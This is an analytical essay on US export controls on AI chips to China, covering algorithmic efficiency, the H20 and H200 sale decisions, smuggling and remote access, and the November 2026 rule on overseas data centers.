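Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result about sixfold a year. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

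That is a small number by the industry's standards. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second. At an average of 40 percent of that speed, about 33,000 H100s can complete 10^26 operations in ninety days. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is equivalent to more than 25 times as many H100s. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's very strongest ones may have used more.

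DeepSeek's record supports the same point. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, while DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 for R1, about a ninetieth as many. The two models came out a month apart and scored about the same on Epoch AI's index. But R1 makes up some of the difference in training compute by reasoning at length when it answers, and Epoch AI considers Grok 3 inefficient for its size.

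A simple calculation, offered as an illustration and not taken from Miller, connects efficiency to delay. Suppose a leader trains a model, and a follower has a tenth as much compute, never gets any more, and learns every new method at once. If methods improve sixfold a year, then after *t* years the same model takes 1/6^*t* of the original compute. The follower can repeat the run when 6^*t* = 10, so *t* = ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3 years. Other ratios give other delays:

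| Leader's advantage in compute | Follower's delay |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 months |
| 5 times | 11 months |
| 10 times | 15 months |
| 20 times | 20 months |

Chinese models trail by seven or eight months, which in this illustrative calculation corresponds to a threefold compute disadvantage. Yet Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If the calculation is roughly right, something is cutting the delay by about half.

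The most likely candidate is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in compute several-fold but doesn't close it. Stealing a model would shorten the delay further, because even a model that took tens of thousands of GPUs to train is a file that can be copied. Any growth in the follower's own compute would also shorten the delay. If that compute doubled every year, the delay would fall from 15 months to 11.

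The delay is longer for a follower who cannot copy the leaders' research results and has to repeat much of the work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) shows that most research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models rather than the final training run. Some methods also save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a technique that saves about a tenth in small runs and three quarters in very large ones. A follower with small runs would gain little from learning it. Leading American companies have also largely stopped publishing their methods.

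Miller asked Heim whether algorithmic improvements are like recipes that anyone can copy or depend on knowledge that people acquire only by doing the work, a question Miller could not answer himself. Soviet chipmakers had failed because they lacked this kind of unwritten knowledge. Heim thought it might matter less in AI because the field is much younger. Other developers quickly reproduced reasoning models, which suggests he was right.

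Compute remains important. Developers find better methods largely by running experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But methods discovered on American chips spread to people who do not have those chips, so a lead in chips is weaker evidence of a lead in models.

### Whether the controls have failed

At Carnegie Mellon in February 2026, Miller suggested that without the controls China might already have become a global leader in AI. This is Regan's paraphrase, so not much can be inferred from the exact wording. Still, it seems to conflict with Miller's judgment seven months earlier that the controls had barely slowed Chinese models. If so, those models should not have been much better without the controls.

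The two statements are consistent if leadership means more than models. In the July essay's alternative history, China has the world's second-best maker of AI chips, enough compute to serve its own people, and probably data centers abroad. With the models it has today as well, China could fairly be called "a global leader". If Miller meant that China would lead in models, he needs a further argument. A steady lag does not show whether the controls held China back, because without them China might have caught up or might have lagged just as much.

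Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations supported the chip controls in the Washington Post in 2022 but now thinks they are failing. In the Council's 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he argued that smuggling and cloud computing had made them very hard to enforce. His guest, Chris McGuire, who had helped design the controls, agreed that a Chinese developer could legally train its next model entirely on an American company's cloud. Mallaby also thought that a lead of three to six months was too short to matter. A country can gain more than that by quickly putting a slightly older model to work in its factories and army.

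Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that treating chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated because of efficient algorithms. Kaplan's figures, published seven months later, strengthen this argument considerably. If a few tens of thousands of H100s can train a model near the frontier, no plausible level of enforcement will keep a country of China's size from training one.

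McGuire answered that controls become more punishing as the best models require more chips. He pointed out that Chinese companies all say they are short of compute, and that faster adoption could not overcome a lead of 18 to 24 months. Epoch AI partly supports him. It doubts that the gap will narrow much over the next two or three years, and quotes Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that it may be widening. But the controls are four years old, and the lag is still much closer to Mallaby's figure than to McGuire's. The critics are right that the controls have not kept China from building very good models. Their case is weaker on how many people and businesses those models can serve, where the American advantage appears to be several times larger.

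### Miller's four uncertainties

Miller ended his July 2025 assessment with four things that he thought would decide how much the controls matter:

1. **How fast China can expand chip production.** Miller considered this the most important. Output has grown since, but memory may soon limit it.
2. **Whether smuggling can continue on a large scale.** He included illegal access to American cloud services, where he suspected that the controls might be "surprisingly leaky."
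3. **What happens to the scaling laws.** If progress keeps moving from training toward inference, Miller expected Chinese companies to go on building excellent models and to struggle to run them for enough people. Falling prices work against this. Stewart reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been dropping about 13-fold a year, so a fixed stock of chips can do far more each year, although users keep asking for better models and longer reasoning.
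4. **Whether the economic gains come from the most capable models or from specialized products.** Miller thought China better placed if specialized products matter more, because they may need less compute. Fortune (2026) similarly describes the two countries as running parallel races under different constraints.

Miller has also given a reason to doubt the fourth point. He told ChinaTalk that Beijing seemed to favor robotics and industrial AI over consumer products, hoping to get more from limited compute. But developers learn a great deal from consumers and office workers who use their models every day, and he compared doing without those users to balancing on a one-legged stool.

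## Whether to sell AI chips to China or withhold them

The US government could relieve much of China's chip shortage by letting Nvidia sell there, and since April 2025 it has changed its mind about this more than once. Miller thinks the decision depends on which part of the AI industry the United States most wants to protect.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under the American export limits of October 2023 and introduced it in China in early 2024. The limits covered processing speed but not memory, so the chip had a slow processor and some of the fastest memory in the world. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped the sales by sending letters to chipmakers, which is quicker than writing a regulation. It reversed itself in July and granted Nvidia licenses in August in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent, and he called the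 chip "obsolete."

Lennart Heim disagreed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a discussion that month with Miller and the host, Jordan Schneider. The H20 calculates about a seventh as fast as the H100, so it is a poor chip for training. But it reads 4 terabytes a second from memory, faster than both the H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C, which reads 3.2 terabytes a second.

Memory can matter more than processor speed in inference, as a rough calculation shows. If a model consists of 70 billion numbers of one byte each, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes to produce the next word for a single user, which takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic is about two operations per number, and even the H20's slow processor finishes it in about one millisecond, so a faster processor would just be idle for longer. Memory matters less when a chip serves many people at once, because it can read the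 model once for all of them. In this example, the processor becomes the bottleneck at around 18 users. Memory matters more again with reasoning models, because the chip also has to reread a separate record of each user's text, and that record grows as the model reasons.

Miller said the H20 decision therefore depended on the purpose of the controls. A government that wants to stop China from training advanced models should limit calculating speed, while one that wants to constrain inference should limit memory. Heim thought it was hard to target controls that precisely because AI keeps changing. Reasoning models had made the H20 more useful since its release, and developers also use inference to generate text for training their next models.

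Heim worried even more about quantity. Nvidia was projected to sell a million H20s, five times the number of AI chips that Lutnick expected from Huawei in 2025.

### The H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump cleared a much stronger chip, the H200, for sale to China, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue, according to Wang and Delach in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has faster memory, so it is good at both training and inference. Trump had also considered a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*.

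A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case licenses for exporting AI chips to China. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. A million H200s would have more computing power than all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Beijing was slow to accept the chips, as Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026) reported in January. In May, Fedasiuk (2026), in *What is going on with H200 chip sales to China?*, blamed infighting in both governments and thought China might formally agree to import chips that its AI companies already wanted. Legal sales probably stayed small. When Miller explained in November how China gets Nvidia chips, he mentioned smuggling and foreign data centers but not licensed imports.

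### Who gains from a limit

American companies disagree about these sales because a limit that costs one company money protects another. Miller (2025) described this pattern in *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China*, published in the Washington Post two days after the H200 decision. He asks which layer of the "tech stack", from chipmaking tools up to AI services, is best to control.

| What the US restricts | Who loses sales | Who faces weaker Chinese competition |
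|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | ASML and other toolmakers | TSMC and other chipmakers |
| AI chips | Nvidia and its rival AMD | Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and AI developers such as Anthropic |

Heim pointed out that limits on selling chipmaking tools to China help Nvidia by keeping Huawei weak, so Nvidia has good reason to support those limits while opposing limits on chips. By August 2025, American policy had moved close to that position. Heim thought that if any controls had to go, those on chips should go first, and said he would object far more to sales of EUV machines.

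Miller was puzzled at the time that the large cloud companies had said nothing, since Chinese cloud companies with Nvidia chips would compete with them. Heim said they kept quiet because they depended on Nvidia and feared offending Huang. Anthropic could speak freely because it was moving toward chips from Google and Amazon.

Within months Microsoft and Amazon had backed the Gain AI Act, a proposed addition to the annual defense bill. As Miller describes it, the act would have required the Commerce Department to give Congress 30 days' notice before approving sales of high-end AI chips to China, and would have allowed Congress to block the sales. Jim Banks, a Republican close to Trump, introduced the Senate version, and Elizabeth Warren supported it. The White House successfully lobbied to keep the act out of the final bill.

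Miller attributes the companies' change of position to the prospect of AliCloud and Huawei Cloud using America's best chips to compete for customers abroad. That is convincing, particularly because Microsoft had opposed an earlier Biden administration rule limiting chip sales to more than 150 countries, including many where it might want to build. But Miller also mentions several years of chip shortages, which supply a simpler motive, since a company that cannot buy enough chips has reason to object when its supplier looks for more customers.

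Miller used the same analysis against Trump's 25 percent fee. Big technology companies often earn higher margins than that on AI services, so every customer a Chinese cloud wins with American chips could cost the rest of the American industry more than the fee brings in. The argument holds only for customers an American company might otherwise have served. It is a reasonable concern in Brazil or Indonesia but much less so inside China, where American clouds are unlikely to replace Alibaba.

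Milton Mueller, a critic of the controls, directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group. His *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* attributes the controls partly to lobbying by a few large American companies that want protection from foreign competitors. Miller's account of who gains fits that charge quite well. Microsoft would benefit from weaker Chinese competition whether or not the controls made anyone safer, so its support is poor evidence that the controls improve safety.

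### The case for selling

The best-known advocate of selling inside the administration was David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency (not the David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations who interviewed Miller). Sacks wanted to sell China as many chips as possible so that its companies would stay "addicted" to American products and Huawei would struggle to find customers. These companies depend mainly on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Developers who have spent years writing code for CUDA have to adapt much of it to move to Huawei.

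Huang argued that exports are critical to Nvidia's market share and therefore to American technological leadership. SemiWiki, a chip industry site, contrasts Miller's emphasis on computing power with Huang's view that leadership will go to the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) repeats the common warning that China will get better at making its own chips if it can't get American ones.

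The money is the least persuasive part of the case for selling. Schneider put demand for the H20 at $10 to $15 billion, so a 15 percent share would have brought the government at most $2.25 billion. He thought Nvidia, then worth $4 trillion, would do fine without the sales. Heim was willing to trade the H20 for a concession that improved national security, but not for cash.

Another Brookings argument for sales, from February 2026, was based on the premise that AI progress had plateaued, in which case extra chips would bring China little. That premise has turned out to be wrong, since scores on Epoch AI's index have kept climbing.

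Mueller objects more fundamentally that AI is an information technology with mostly civilian uses and that its development is not a race with a finish line. He compares the chip controls with American limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s. The government gave those up after businesses and civil society groups protested, and American companies went on to lead the market. The comparison has a weakness, because encryption is mathematics that a programmer abroad can write down, while only a few companies can make an H200. The comparison works better for AI models, which anyone can copy once they are public.

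### How dependent China would let itself become

Miller did not dismiss the addiction argument. He said that both sides wanted the United States to lead in AI but disagreed about how to get there. He turned the argument into empirical questions, starting with "how addicted are they willing to become?" He also asked how dependent the United States could make China, and whether it could use that dependence later. Chipmakers that adopt EUV machines need perhaps a decade to replace them, and Miller wanted to know whether AI chips would create the same kind of dependence.

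Heim thought the tie would be much weaker. He described leaving CUDA as a one-time effort, which Google had already made when it moved to its own chips. He also thought China would improve its factories whatever happened to Nvidia, because smartphones pay for much of the progress in chipmaking and the Chinese government considers the industry vital. He said Volkswagen's enormous sales in China did not stop the Chinese carmaker BYD. Meanwhile, every imported chip would add to China's computing power during the years when Heim thought AI might become decisive.

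Beijing's conduct since then has mostly supported Heim's argument. Soon after the July 2025 reversal, China's Ministry of State Security warned about spying through foreign chips, and the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 contained a remote "kill switch." State television repeated the accusation. In September the government barred major technology companies from buying Nvidia chips. Yang (2025) describes another case against Nvidia under China's anti-monopoly law.

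Miller offered three explanations for the warnings about the H20, and thought that all of them might be partly true:

- **Fear.** The security services may have believed the warnings. Congress was discussing a bill to make AI chips report their location, although Heim said its purpose was to catch smuggling through countries such as Malaysia.
- **Protection for Huawei.** Officials may have wanted to push private companies toward Chinese chips.
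- **Bargaining.** China may have been pressing Nvidia to lobby Washington for more, such as access to high-bandwidth memory.

Events since August 2025 offer a rough test of Beijing's motives. If Beijing had mainly been holding out for a better chip, the H200 should have satisfied it, but it hesitated again. That supports fear or protection as the motive, though China may still have been bargaining for memory or chipmaking tools. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, interprets the September ban as a sign that China was confident in its own chips. That confidence is hard to reconcile with how much Nvidia hardware Chinese companies kept using abroad.

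So the Chinese government is unwilling to let its companies become as dependent as Sacks hoped, even if the companies would accept it. Selling more chips cannot overcome that, because Beijing can always stop the purchases. The same record also weakens the claim that American restrictions are what drive China toward self-sufficiency. Mueller cites a $47 billion state fund for the domestic chip industry, which China launched in May 2024, when Nvidia could sell the H20 there without a license.

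### Taiwan

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery and called the H200 clearance a good decision, has given a different reason to sell. He argues that China has something to lose by attacking Taiwan as long as it relies on chips made there, and that cutting off the supply would remove that restraint.

Heim accepted this only "on the margin." Schneider guessed that AI chips would rank about twelfth among a Chinese leader's concerns, behind matters such as the army's reliability and American willingness to fight. He added that an American lead in AI could even make war less likely, if it convinced Beijing that China would lose.

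Miller replied that most of the advanced chips China gets from Taiwan are processors for phones and personal computers, and that AI chips are a small share. China would therefore depend on Taiwan even if it never received another AI chip. He also noted that SMIC was still using its best production lines to make large numbers of smartphone chips, which a government obsessed with AI would be unlikely to allow. This is good evidence about Beijing's priorities in 2025, but Thompson's argument will become stronger if AI comes to matter more to Xi Jinping.

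### From selling chips to renting them

Heim suggested in August 2025 that if the United States wanted China to have computing power, it should rent out that power rather than sell chips. Chinese companies could use American chips in American-run data centers, and the United States could cut off their access later, whereas after a sale it could only withhold future deliveries. Miller had written in the Financial Times in 2024 that the chip war was becoming a cloud war.

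Chinese companies were already renting chips on a large scale, with less American control than Heim had in mind. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

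Scrutiny of Huang's ties to a former head of Megaspeed led him to resign in November 2026, though Nvidia reinstated him within two weeks. While he was out, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against what BIS (2026) called the circumvention of its limits through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives its main terms, in force since November 19:

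- Data centers need a license to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China.
- Exporters need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American buyers.

Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, adds that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies must identify their end users. By Miller's logic, the exception for American buyers should please Microsoft and Amazon, because their local competitors in those five countries now find it harder to get chips. The rule also bears out Mueller's warning that controls on chips cannot work without spreading to "ever-expanding parts of the digital economy." The controls first covered chips, then tools, then memory, and now cover the customers of data centers in Malaysia.

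Miller reviewed the situation that month in a Financial Times column, which the Straits Times reprinted as *The chip war's next battleground* (2026) and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan translated as *المعركة التالية هي حرب الرقائق* (2026). He reports that the new restrictions caused Chinese AI stocks to slump. The slump is the first real answer to his question about whether the United States could use China's dependence. Investors evidently thought it could, but a fall in share prices does not show how much computing power Chinese companies will lose or how quickly they can replace it.

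The column also shows how much Miller's view of the loopholes has changed since he played down smuggling to senators in December 2025. He now writes that smuggled chips and foreign data centers together may supply half of China's computing power or more. Most of that could be rented abroad, so the new figure does not flatly contradict his testimony. But Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that is roughly a million chips, many times more than the largest smuggling case on record could have involved.

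On chip sales, the column describes the contest without recommending a policy. Miller writes that business leaders in both countries hoped the truce Trump and Xi agreed in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 would last, partly because of the later H200 clearance. But he thinks both governments treated the truce as a calculated pause, giving China time to reduce its reliance on foreign chips and the United States time to find other sources of rare earths. Neither country has finished. Miller expects China to spend more than twice as much on imported chips this year as on imported oil, while Japan has warned that its companies are months from running out of yttrium, which is used in chips and aircraft and whose export China restricts.

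The truce expires in January 2027, and a summit in Shenzhen in November ended without an extension. The November rule, which targets remote access and third countries, appears to leave the H200 licenses in place, but Congress may intervene. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed reviewing licenses for advanced chips, much as the Gain AI Act would have done.
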